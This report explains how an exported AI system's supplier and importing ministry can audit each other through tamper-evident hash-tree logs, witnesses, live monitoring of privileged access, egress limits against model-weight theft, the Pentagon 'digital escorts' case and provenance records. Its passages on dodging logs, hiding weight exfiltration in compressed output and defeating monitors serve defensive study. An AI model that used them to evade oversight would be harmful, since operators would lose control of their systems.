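Forward security assumes an honest start, which is a bigger difficulty for an exported system. In the model Crosby and Wallach describe, the logger behaves properly until some moment of failure, and can tamper undetectably with anything it logs afterwards. This fits a contractor who steals a password in the third month, but not a ministry that decides to deceive its supplier, because the ministry has controlled the server from the first day and can copy k(1) before writing any records.

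The ministry also objects that if the supplier holds k(1) to check the log, it can forge one, because a MAC uses the same key to make and check tags. Digital signatures with evolving keys avoid this problem but take more computing time.

### Hash trees and their proofs

Crosby and Wallach do not assume that the logger is honest, even at the start. In their design, it must keep proving to outsiders that it hasn't changed the log. A hash chain makes these proofs large, because proving that one record belongs to the log requires going through the rest of the chain. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at 800 megabytes, compared with 3 kilobytes in their own design.

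They did this with a hash tree, or Merkle tree. The program hashes each record. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this step until a single hash, the root, remains. N(1–2) is the hash that covers records 1 and 2, N(1–4) is the one that covers records 1 to 4, and so on. In a tree of eight records, the root is N(1–8).

To prove that record 6 is in this tree, the ministry sends the supplier the record and three hashes: N(5), N(7–8) and N(1–4). The supplier hashes record 6 to get N(6) and then works upwards:

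N(5–6) = H(N(5), N(6))

N(5–8) = H(N(5–6), N(7–8))

N(1–8) = H(N(1–4), N(5–8))

If the result equals the root that the supplier already has, record 6 was in the log when the ministry sent that root. This is called an inclusion proof. It needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds one level. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one record is among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, plus the record itself.

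A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log that had three records at the last check and now has seven. The logger sends five hashes: N(1–2), N(3), N(4), N(5–6) and N(7). The auditor rebuilds the old root from N(1–2), N(3) and a placeholder for the empty part of the tree, and the new root from all five hashes. If both match the roots received earlier, the auditor knows, without reading any records, that the first three are the same in both versions. If the ministry deleted record 48377 from the tree after sending a root that covered it, it could no longer produce a valid consistency proof from that root.

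The web uses this method on a large scale. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and a false certificate would let a criminal impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that anyone can search for false certificates. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't supply one, that failure is evidence of misconduct.

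The supplier's engineers could demand similar receipts. When Lindqvist's session closes, the ministry's gateway would return a signed receipt for each record, and the supplier would keep the receipts. If the ministry later edited the records to blame Lindqvist for the filter, it couldn't supply proofs that matched the receipts. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype Beshane built that issues such receipts, each with a field stating whether the record had reached the disk. Receipts offer less protection against the ministry's own administrator, because no outsider took part in the Sunday evening session to receive one.

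### Two versions of the same log

A hash tree doesn't prevent the ministry from keeping a second one. It could show its national auditor a log that contains the filter change and the supplier one that doesn't. Each log would grow consistently from one root to the next and pass every check. The theorem about tips, which Kao calls "non-equivocation", rules out only two different logs with the same tip, so an operator can send out two tips without violating it.

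If a logger shows different versions of the log to different people, they can detect the fraud by comparing the roots they received. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors share the roots they have seen, or the logger publishes each root where everyone can read it. The design requires at least one incorruptible auditor. An early IETF draft of Certificate Transparency also relies on comparing roots and checking consistency proofs to detect this fraud.

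A witness is an outside party that does this work routinely. It keeps the last root it saw, asks the ministry for a consistency proof to the new one, and signs the new root if the proof holds. The ministry and the supplier might appoint three witnesses, such as a university, an accounting firm and a public body in a third country, and accept only roots that two of them have signed. Any two pairs share a witness, so the ministry could get two conflicting roots accepted only if a witness was dishonest or careless.

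The witness can also be a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares this with storing the hashes locally, sending signed summaries, using a transparency log, and paying a timestamping authority. The paper finds that only the blockchain works for parties who never agreed on whom to trust. A supplier and a ministry can name their witnesses in the contract they sign before the system ships, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may then be cheaper and simpler.

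Using a blockchain can be cheap. Recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These estimates combine measured computing charges with assumed prices. At the lower rate, recording a root every minute would cost about $3.30 a day.

The table shows whether an auditor who runs every available check would detect each kind of tampering.

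| Tampering | Hash chain kept only on the server | Forward-secure keys, intruder arrives later | Hash tree, one outsider holds the roots | Hash tree, witnesses compare roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an old record | No, if the administrator recomputes the later hashes | Yes, if the record predates the intruder | Yes, if a root already covers the record | Yes, if a root already covers the record |
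| Deleting an old record | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the record predates the intruder | Yes, if a root already covers the record | Yes, if a root already covers the record |
| Cutting off the newest records | No | Only if the intruder can't restore an older tag | Only back to the last root sent out | Only back to the last root sent out |
| Showing auditors different versions | No | Only for records that predate the intruder | No | Yes |

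A hash chain reveals the same edits and deletions as the tree if an outsider holds the chain's latest hash, but the outsider needs the whole chain to check the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several of these cases by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those at the final record. It exposed no forks, where two versions of the log exist. With the tree and outside roots added, the system caught everything. The 90% figure overstates the chain's protection, because the simulated attacker evidently left the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed them would have escaped detection at every position.

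### Sending only the hashes abroad

Hashes can give the supplier evidence without the ministry handing over its records. The ministry keeps the log, builds the tree and sends out only signed roots. One 32-byte root a minute comes to about 46 kilobytes a day, plus the signatures. In the design of Bindschaedler and colleagues, even the tree contains no sensitive text. The operator encrypts the full content of each entry and stores it separately, so the tree holds only a hash of that content and a few plain details, such as the time and the name of the tool used.

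What the supplier can verify depends on how much the ministry sends.

| The supplier receives | It can verify | It still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Signed roots and consistency proofs | The ministry committed to a log of a certain length by a certain time, and every later version extends it | What any record contains, or whether the ministry still has the text |
| Also one entry without its content, and an inclusion proof | That entry was in the log when the ministry sent the root | What the person actually did |
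| Also the decrypted content of that entry | The content is what the ministry committed to at the time | Whether the content was true, and whether other events are missing |

The first row needs a qualification. If the administrator wipes the text of record 48377 but leaves its hash in the tree, all later consistency proofs still succeed, because they involve only hashes. The supplier learns of the loss when it asks for that record and the ministry cannot produce text that matches the hash. To look for such losses, the supplier can request a random sample of records. If the ministry has damaged 1% of the records, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it has damaged a single record in a million, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it. Alternatively, an inspector whom both sides accept could check every stored record against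 its hash inside the ministry, so that no text leaves the country.

A hash doesn't hide a record that is short and predictable enough to guess. If the supplier knows that one of five administrators issued one of 20 commands at some second on Sunday, there are only 8.64 million possibilities (5 × 20 × 86,400), and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. An inclusion proof often contains the hash of a neighbouring record, which is enough to check each guess. The ministry can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it discloses the record.

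To disclose three records out of a thousand, the ministry needs a separate encryption key for each. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive these from a key for the whole batch:

record key = F(batch key, record identifier)

F is a one-way function, so a supplier with three record keys can't work out the batch key or any other record key. But if a court orders the ministry to hand over the batch key, every record in the batch becomes readable.

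The arrangement depends on roots arriving on schedule. An operator may hold back a root while it decides what the log should contain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that somebody monitor for late roots. A contract could treat a late root as an incident, but it can't force the ministry to open a record. A valid root is of little use to a supplier if the ministry refuses to show the records it covers.

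### Events that never reach the log

No cryptography applied to a log can reveal an event that left no record. Suppose a technician in the ministry's data centre removes a spare disk that holds a copy of the weights, and no software records it. The log is identical to the one that would exist if nobody had touched the server, so its hashes, roots and proofs are identical too.

The designers of these systems mostly accept this. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. According to an internet draft quoted in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

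Hashes, like signatures, can't make a record true. The tree protects a false "filter on" entry as well as a correct one. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious participant could insert garbage in the log, and their guarantee covers an event only after somebody has correctly inserted it.

Operators can narrow the gap in other ways. A logging program can write a "still running" record every minute, so that an administrator who stops it leaves a visible break in the log, though one who replaces the program can keep writing these records. Remote attestation can supply evidence of which software wrote the log. Records from equipment that somebody else controls also help. If a network provider's counter shows 140 gigabytes leaving the building on a night when the ministry's log shows no copying, the ministry would need to explain the discrepancy.

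A gateway can also refuse to carry out an action until its record is safely stored. This prevents an action from going ahead while its record is lost in a crash, which can happen by accident. It doesn't help with the technician and the disk.

### Speed, losses and crashes

Shaw tested a service that works on this principle. It decides whether an AI agent may take an action, and it writes each decision to a hash chain in a database before replying. If it can't write the record, it refuses to give a decision. Shaw sent it 30 requests a second in 75-second runs and deliberately caused faults, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control five times each, for a total of 70 runs, then compared the answers the client had received with the records in the chain and found that none of the 125,112 decisions was missing.

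In a separate test, Shaw let the database confirm each record before writing it to disk, a common setting that saves time. Crashing the database then destroyed the records of seven decisions that the client had already received, with at least one lost in each of five runs. The lost records were the newest ones, so all five chains still passed verification, as they would have if an administrator had deleted the same records.

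The clean result has limits because five repetitions per fault can't establish how often a rare loss would occur, Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it, and the tests didn't include a power failure or a dishonest operator. The faults also produced 287 decisions that the service recorded but the client never received, and 4,548 that arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the standard client software would have given up. A record that the gateway approved an export of weights therefore doesn't establish that the export took place.

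Both systems recovered quickly. Shaw's service usually resumed normal work within a second after a fault ended, and took five seconds in the slowest runs. Beshane's prototype took 961 milliseconds to reopen, validate and sort a log of 100,000 records.

The 2026 papers measured speed on different machines and timed different things, so the figures below don't rank the systems.

| System and task | Test conditions | Result |
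|---|---|---|
| Shaw: complete decision, with its record on disk | Windows laptop, one customer, 99% of answers within half a second | Median of 58.5 a second; 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions |
| Beshane: signed record, not yet forced to disk | Apple M4 Pro, four threads, 2,048-byte prompts | 27,193 a second; median delay 0.14 milliseconds |
| Beshane: signed record, forced to disk each time | Same | About 242 a second; median delay 16 milliseconds |
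| Bindschaedler and colleagues: chained record with tree and outside roots | One Apple computer, 10,000 synthetic events | Median delay 0.048 milliseconds; 512 bytes a record, against 272 for a plain log |
| Kao: hashing and signing one record | Server with 16 cores at 3.0 GHz, one thread, synthetic events | 0.028 milliseconds |

Hashing and signing take a small fraction of a millisecond. Beshane's prototype became about 112 times slower when it waited for the disk after every record, and extra threads didn't help, because a single log has to order its records one at a time. Disk waits were a smaller part of the delay in Shaw's system, where each new record locked the chain for about 13 milliseconds and waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of those. Much of the rest was spent on messages between the service and its database.

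Human administrators rarely need more than this. Logs of what every program on a server does are much larger, and the logger can silently drop records. Zhao and colleagues compared several loggers that record programs' requests to the operating system. They ran seven demanding workloads with 16 threads on 36-core virtual machines, repeating each experiment 30 times. Depending on the workload, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of its records, while Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%.

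Zhao and colleagues attribute Nitro's low losses to designing the tags and the buffering of records together. eAudit, a logger without cryptographic protection, lost at most 4.9% of records, but when they added Nitro's tags to it without redesigning the rest, it lost between 10% and 52%. Ordinary workloads are lighter than the ones tested, but an administrator could deliberately create a heavy one to hide the copying of model weights, so the log should also count the records it drops.

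For an exported system, the distance to the log also matters. For each record, Shaw's service kept the chain locked while it exchanged four messages with its database, before the final confirmation. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, roughly what a connection between continents might add, the service delivered about one decision a second. With 250 milliseconds each way, it delivered one every eight seconds. A supplier that insisted on storing every record in its own database abroad before any action could proceed would impose similar waits. A few engineers might tolerate them, but a busy AI agent could hardly work. If the ministry stores records locally and sends a root abroad every minute, it avoids the delay, but its administrator has up to a minute to remove a record before any outsider holds a hash that covers it.

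## Watching privileged access while it happens

If someone copies the weights in two minutes, even a perfect log can't undo it. Interrupting an act like this requires a person or an automated system to monitor privileged access as it happens.

### Rules, habits and observers

The simplest live check is a fixed rule, such as "raise an alert if any account except the serving software's reads the weights". A program checks every new record against the rules. The *Cloud Security Playbook Overview*, from the US Defense Department's chief information officer, recommends managing logs with security information and event management (SIEM) tools or similar ones. A SIEM tool gathers logs from many machines in one place and raises the alerts. Fixed rules are easy for a ministry and a supplier to agree on, but they catch only what somebody anticipated.

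Another method compares an account's current activity with its past activity. The software builds a profile of the hours when the account usually connects, the machines it uses and how much data it reads, then flags departures from that pattern. If Lindqvist, the supplier's engineer, has read between one and three gigabytes on each of 40 earlier nights, a night with 140 gigabytes stands out even if no rule forbids it. But a patient insider can read slightly more each week until large volumes look normal. Real emergencies also look suspicious, because everyone does unusual things at unusual hours. An exported system may have little history to compare against, since a supplier's engineer might connect only twice a year. In that case, it is probably more useful to compare the session with other engineers' sessions for the same kind of repair.

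Approving a session in advance does not control what happens during it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorise each of an AI agent's actions as it occurs, instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start, and that a person should be able to step in while the agent is working. The same reasoning applies to human administrators, but approving every command would slow them down. An engineer who types 300 commands and waits 20 seconds for each approval spends 100 minutes waiting. It makes more sense to let ordinary commands through and hold only the few that need a second person's approval anyway.

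A person watching the engineer's screen during the session can notice things that no rule describes. An engineer who came to fix a memory fault has no obvious reason to open the system prompt, and an observer might ask about it. This works only if the observer knows what a memory repair normally looks like.

Whoever watches a session also needs the power to end it. People react too slowly to stop some acts, including the two-minute copy, so the software should pause those automatically and let a person decide whether they may continue. Pausing is also safer than disconnecting the engineer, which could leave a patch half installed and the model unusable. Only the ministry has this power, because its administrators don't pass through any gateway the supplier controls.

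### Two hundred false alerts a day

Live review can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose the administrators of a large data centre and their scripts run 200,000 privileged commands a day, and the detection software wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 200 false alerts a day, or 73,000 a year. If people commit five bad acts a year and the software catches all five, about one alert in 14,600 is real.

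At five minutes each, the alerts take nearly 17 hours a day to review, and the reviewers find a real problem about once every ten weeks. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time, and tired reviewers may gradually start doing this.

Catching all five bad acts each year instead of four hardly changes this, because the 73,000 false alerts remain. For one alert in ten to be real, the software could raise only 45 false alerts a year, or one for every 1.6 million commands. It seems unlikely that any general-purpose detector could achieve that on work as varied as system administration.

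The most effective way to reduce false alerts is to monitor fewer commands. Most privileged commands check the state of a machine or run a scheduled task. If only 100 a day touch the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the encryption keys or the log settings, the same error rate produces one false alert every ten days, and a person could read all 100. However, someone may do harm through a command that isn't monitored.

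Requiring two warning signs before raising an alert also helps, for example an unusual hour and an unusual volume of data. If each sign appears on 0.1% of harmless commands and the two are independent, both appear together on only 73 harmless commands a year. If each also appears in 80% of bad acts, the pair catches 64% of them, or about three of the five, and roughly one alert in 24 is real. In practice the signs are rarely independent, because an emergency repair at night could set off both, so there would be more false alarms than this.

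Software can also clear alerts that match approved work, such as a read of the weights that coincides with a planned restart. But it has to compare the actual command with the approved one. Lindqvist had a valid ticket when the system prompt changed, and a program that only checked for a ticket would have dismissed the alert. Grouping alerts by session saves more time, since one repair script may break the same rule 150 times and a reviewer can settle all 150 alerts with one question.

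Decoy files produce very few false alarms. The ministry can leave a file that looks like a copy of the weights in a place where no one has any reason to open it, and treat any access as serious. It has to exempt the backup software, which reads every file.

Five real cases of misuse a year are too few to measure whether the monitoring works. The organisation can have a trusted employee carry out harmless imitations of misuse at random times and count how many the reviewers notice. These tests also give the reviewers something to find when real misuse is rare.

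Monitoring is easier for a single ministry than for a large cloud company. If the supplier's engineers run 500 commands a day at the ministry, the 0.1% error rate yields one false alert every two days, and a person could reasonably watch every session.

### Limiting what leaves the building

A limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing language model output, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The equipment that enforces the limit only has to count bytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits.

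Suppose that the aim is to make the theft of a one-terabyte model take at least six months, the period that a US export rule used in its own test. Half a year is about 15.8 million seconds, so

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,400 bytes a second

That is about 63 kilobytes a second, or 5.5 gigabytes a day. The limit must cover all outgoing traffic combined, because if each account had its own allowance, several accounts could together exceed it. The next table shows how long other items would take to send at the same rate if each used the whole allowance.

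| What leaves | Size | Time at 63 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 6 months |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 46 days |
| Model with 70 billion learned numbers | 140 gigabytes | 26 days |
| Adapter from fine-tuning | 200 megabytes | 53 minutes |
| System prompt | 10 kilobytes | Less than a fifth of a second |

The limit therefore protects large models well but does little to protect small secrets such as the citizens' letters. An engineer could send thousands of them in a few minutes.

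*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression weakens the limit, because a thief may accept a slightly worse copy that is much smaller. If a copy a quarter of the original size is good enough, the limit has to fall to about 16 kilobytes a second for the theft to still take six months.

The lowest workable limit depends on the legitimate traffic. If the ministry's model drafts 10,000 letters a day of 3,000 characters each, 30 megabytes of text leave the server daily, about half a percent of the daily allowance. The ministry could set the limit at 60 megabytes a day, twice what it needs. Sending out a terabyte would then take more than 45 years, or more than 11 if it were compressed to a quarter of its size.

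A busy commercial service has a much smaller safety margin. If 100,000 people are reading answers at once and each receives 200 characters a second, the service sends out 20 megabytes a second, or a terabyte every 14 hours. A thief who disguised the weights as answers and used 1% of that traffic could steal a terabyte in 58 days.

Defenders can also compress the text their service sends. Ordinary text generally compresses better than weights, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using this difference to set tighter limits. If the service shrinks its text to a tenth and the thief shrinks the weights to a quarter, the defender gains a factor of 2.5, but a busy service's output would still be far above 63 kilobytes a second. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The strong model would send only a few bits in answer to short questions, and the weaker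 model would write the full text for users.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends letting messages leave the data centre only in reply to incoming requests. This stops a program inside from sending data unprompted, but an accomplice outside could still send requests. The paper therefore combines the rule with traffic monitoring and identity checks on users. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* adds limits on transfers between machines inside the data centre, which would slow a thief who first had to gather the weights in one place.

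These limits suit data centres abroad that the supplier runs. If the ministry owns the network equipment, its administrator can raise the limit or connect a cable that bypasses it. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying data out on a disk. Even an honest ministry will sometimes need to send out something large, such as a backup, and each exception to the limit needs its own approval and record.

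### The Pentagon's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft relied on human observers on US defence systems. In July 2025, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud, supervised by "digital escorts" in the United States. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft, which has a global workforce, devised the escorts to get around this rule. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

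An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort would pick it up and meet the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort copied them into the government's system. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised the work at $18 an hour and up. It required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as desirable. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China, or a handful each, though the escorts also worked with engineers in other countries. The number of sessions was less of a problem than the escorts' ability to understand them.

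"We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name such as "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. An escort who became suspicious could end the session and file a report, but this helps little if the escort can't recognise a suspicious command.

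For maintenance on government premises, NIST's guidance already called for escorts who were "technically qualified" as well as cleared and authorised.

Microsoft defended the escorts as one safeguard among several. The company told ProPublica that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer systems, that escorts received training, and that it also reviewed requests internally and ran automated checks on code. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson thought the foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and described the escort's role as providing "a recording and a witness". A recording is useful because an expert can study it later. However, the escorts typed the commands, so a basic log would presumably have named the escort and not the engineer in China. ProPublica found no proof that an escorted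 engineer had attacked the government, but noted that it would be hard to know.

Microsoft soon stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, but the security plan it submitted in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. The Pentagon told ProPublica that escorted engineers from other countries might still be "an acceptable risk". It did not respond when ProPublica asked about the inquiries at the end of the year.

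The Pentagon first tried to fix the arrangement. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon's September 2025 rules banned staff from adversary countries and required escorts to be qualified in the technology they supervised. The rules also required logs to identify the escort and the engineer, with their countries of origin, and to detail the commands run and the settings changed. These rules would have fixed the two main weaknesses if companies could find enough qualified escorts.

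Congress then put the ban into law in December 2025, but accounts of its wording differ. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes a ban on anyone based in China and other adversary countries, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also refers to people physically located in certain nations. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, says the ban applies to citizens of those countries, even when a US citizen supervises them. The difference affects whether the ban covers a Chinese citizen who works in Seattle or an American who works in Shanghai.

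A Pentagon guide dated 30 June 2026 went further, according to the consultancy InfusionPoints in *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). Cloud companies may now use escorts only for physical visits by people without electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery staff. Anyone who can run commands or provide technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves, including a background investigation, and can no longer rely on an escort instead.

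The Pentagon could insist on this because American companies can hire American engineers, at a cost. A ministry that imports an AI system usually can't replace the supplier's engineers with its own citizens. Erickson said of Microsoft's cloud that only the people who worked on a service knew how to fix it. The importer is therefore likely to depend on observers who know less than the engineers they watch.

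### Microsoft's promise to European customers

Microsoft announced Data Guardian, its European service, a month before the escort story appeared. Like the escorts, local staff would supervise engineers elsewhere, but they would also approve the access and leave a tamper-evident record. Microsoft said the service would cover Azure, Microsoft 365 and all its other commercial cloud services. In November 2025, InfoQ (2025) still listed Data Guardian as an upcoming feature.

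Microsoft announced that the people watching these sessions would live in Europe, but did not specify what they would need to know. They might be experienced engineers who understand every command. They might also lack that expertise, like the escorts, and be chosen for living in Europe rather than for holding a security clearance. A customer would want to ask about their qualifications, how many sessions each person watches at once, and how often they have refused or ended one.

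The promise covers remote access by engineers, so it does not apply to a technician in the data centre. It is also unclear whether the promise covers software updates that Microsoft writes elsewhere and installs automatically, which can change a system as much as any repair session.

### What customers can see of the provider's access

Cloud companies also give customers some direct view of access by the companies' own engineers. Microsoft's features differ in whether the customer can refuse access or only learn about it afterwards.

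| Microsoft feature | What the customer gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Lockbox | A request to approve before an engineer sees customer content | Apparently, repairs that change the system without opening customer content |
| Transparency logs (preview) | A monthly email with the subscription accessed, the service, and the engineer's role and office | Hardware in the data centre; any chance to intervene |
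| Data Guardian (announced) | Entries in an access log, through a separate management tool | Physical access; a decision by the customer on each session |

Microsoft presents Lockbox, which controls access to content, as complementary to Data Guardian, which records access to Microsoft's production systems. Lockbox gives the customer the most power of the three features, but the customer has to judge each access request. A duty official who gets a request at two in the morning during an outage will probably approve it.

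The transparency logs arrive too late for monitoring. According to Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)*, the company delivers them on the first Wednesday of each month, so a customer can wait about five weeks to learn of an access that just missed a report. The location field gives the engineer's assigned office, which may not be where the engineer connected from, so a customer can't be sure from it whether anyone connected from outside Europe. The logs can still help a customer check a provider's account of an incident or notice access that matches no support request.

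A ministry that can't judge commands in real time could ask the supplier to submit repairs as finished scripts. An independent expert would read each script in advance and test it on a copy of the system. During the session, the gateway would run only files whose hashes match those of the approved scripts, so the observer wouldn't have to understand the code. This would have dealt with a script like "fix_servers.sh", provided the expert read it properly. It works less well for unfamiliar faults, where engineers have to investigate before they know what to repair. In those cases, the ministry could let the engineer read error logs freely but hold any change until the expert has reviewed it.

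## Tracing a system's changes and uses from its records

On Monday morning, a clerk at the ministry asks the model for a letter disclosing a neighbour's benefit payments, and the model writes it. A week earlier, it refused such requests. Nobody caught the cause in time to prevent the letter, so the ministry has to work backwards from it to find what changed.

### Records of development, administration and use

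Development records describe how people made the model, including the training data, the fine-tuning jobs, the tests and the decision to release it. Administration records describe changes to the running system, such as a new version, an edited system prompt or a grant of access. Use records describe requests, answers and the filter's decisions. In this case, the supplier and the contractor hold most of the development records, and the ministry holds most of the administration and use records.

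| Question | Development | Administration | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ministry let the contractor train on these letters? | Needed | | |
| Who edited the system prompt on Saturday? | | Needed | |
| Has anyone used the model to gather information about a journalist? | | | Needed |
| How many letters went out while the filter was off? | | Needed | Needed |
| Which version wrote this letter, what did it learn from, and who approved it? | Needed | Needed | Needed |
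| Which letters came from any model trained on a certain batch of files? | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The last question requires tracing forwards, from a dataset to every letter it may have influenced. The ministry would need the answer if it discovered that the contractor had trained the system on files that a court had sealed.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, sort the evidence that AI systems leave behind into seven stages, from acquiring data to everyday use. They deliberately leave the stages unordered because the records that explain an event often come from a different stage. They advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and to examine the model itself last, since no reliable method exists for analysing it. They checked their list against one real case, the US investigation of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian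 in 2018 while driving itself. Of the 30 items they list from the public file, 26 were policies, audits and similar documents, and none concerned training data or the training of the model. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well their list would serve an investigation of a fine-tuning job.

### Identifiers that survive a change of hands

To join records from several organisations, an investigator needs an identifier that the records share. Names are unreliable because the contractor may call its adapter "letters-final-2" while the ministry calls it "version 17". A hash works better because everyone who holds the same file can compute the same value.

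However, converting or compressing the file changes its hash, so each conversion needs its own record with the hash before and after. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips, describes a working chain that covers two rounds of training, conversion of the weights, deployment and benchmark tests. Each stage writes a short description, called a manifest, next to the files it produced and sends a copy to a central registry.

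The manifest stored with the files is useful for exports because a ministry that receives the weights may never get access to the supplier's registry. But anyone who can replace the weights can probably edit the manifest too, so someone still has to compare it with the registry's copy. The chain also has no stage for approvals.

A model's version number does not fully identify the system a user was dealing with. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how users of Anthropic's coding tool reported very different problems in the same weeks. Anthropic found three unrelated changes to the product, each affecting a different share of the traffic on its own schedule. The model's weights had not changed, so a customer who had recorded the model version would have seen no change in it.

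The use record should therefore identify the whole configuration. One way to do this is to hash the hashes of its parts:

c = H(base weights, adapter, system prompt, filter settings, serving software, sampling settings)

Sampling settings control how much the model's answers vary at random. If anyone changes one part, c changes. A deployment record lists what each value of c stands for. Retrieval documents change too often for this method, so the use record should list those the model received with each request.

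In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) want suppliers to provide a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the configuration that produced it. They call this model version attestation and list it among the capabilities that investigators still lack. Without it, a regulator who tests a supplier's online service in December can't be sure the service is running the same model that caused harm in November.

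### From the letter to the approval

Suppose the filter stayed on all weekend and Lindqvist, the supplier's engineer, restored version 14 of the system prompt at 23:40 UTC on Friday. The configuration hash changed when Lindqvist edited the prompt, then returned to its old value 26 minutes later. In that case, the ministry can trace the letter back through six records.

| Record | Contents | Link to the next record |
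|---|---|---|
| Use | Draft 90412, written at 07:20 UTC on Monday 9 November under configuration c17 | Configuration hash |
| Deployment | The contractor installed c17 at 13:05 UTC on Friday, with the supplier's base weights and adapter 91be…44d0 | Adapter hash |
| Fine-tuning job | The contractor's job 38 produced this adapter from the base weights and a dataset of old letters | Dataset hash |
| Dataset | 42,000 replies from the ministry's archive, which the ministry had cleared for training | Job number |
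| Evaluation | The contractor tested job 38's adapter on 500 letters for tone and accuracy, but not for refusals | Approval number |
| Approval | On 5 November the head of correspondence approved the adapter for replies about housing | |

These records connect the letter to the contractor's version and show that the ministry approved that version without any evidence about refusals. They also reveal a mistake nobody was looking for. The approval covered housing, but the letter concerned benefits, so somebody extended the model's use without recording a decision. Lindqvist has a good defence.

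The next table removes one record at a time.

| Missing record | Conclusion lost | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Which configuration wrote the letter | The letter's date, if only one configuration was running |
| Deployment | What c17 contained and who installed it | Hashes of the files on the server, if nobody has changed them since |
| Fine-tuning job | Who trained the adapter, and on what | The contractor's own files, or its bills for rented computers |
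| Dataset | Whether the old letters contained similar disclosures | The ministry's archive, if the contractor can identify the letters it used |
| Evaluation | Whether anyone tested refusals before release | New tests, though they can't establish what the approver knew |
| Approval | Whether the ministry accepted this version, and for what purpose | Emails and people's memories |
| Restoration of the prompt | When Lindqvist put version 14 back | The configuration hash in Monday's use record, which at least shows that version 14 was in force |

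A missing approval record could mean that someone lost it or that nobody approved the adapter. Tallam argues that an audit system must distinguish between these possibilities, and suggests that each record include the identifiers of related records. If the evaluation record cites approval 61 and nobody can produce it, the ministry knows that something is missing. The ministry couldn't tell this from an evaluation record with no field for an approval.

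Incomplete records can still help investigators rule out some of what might have happened. If the gateway lost its recording of Lindqvist's session, the ministry would know only that Lindqvist had full administrator rights on server 2 until 01:00 UTC, and would have to treat everything those rights allowed as possible. Each recovered record should shorten that list of possible actions. Tallam used 1,000 synthetic workflows to test a program that draws up such lists, and it never left out an action that had occurred. Tallam's paper defines a good list as one that shrinks as evidence arrives, but then reports as a success that the lists never shrank. This contradiction may be a wording error, but as written, the paper doesn't establish that extra records shorten the list.

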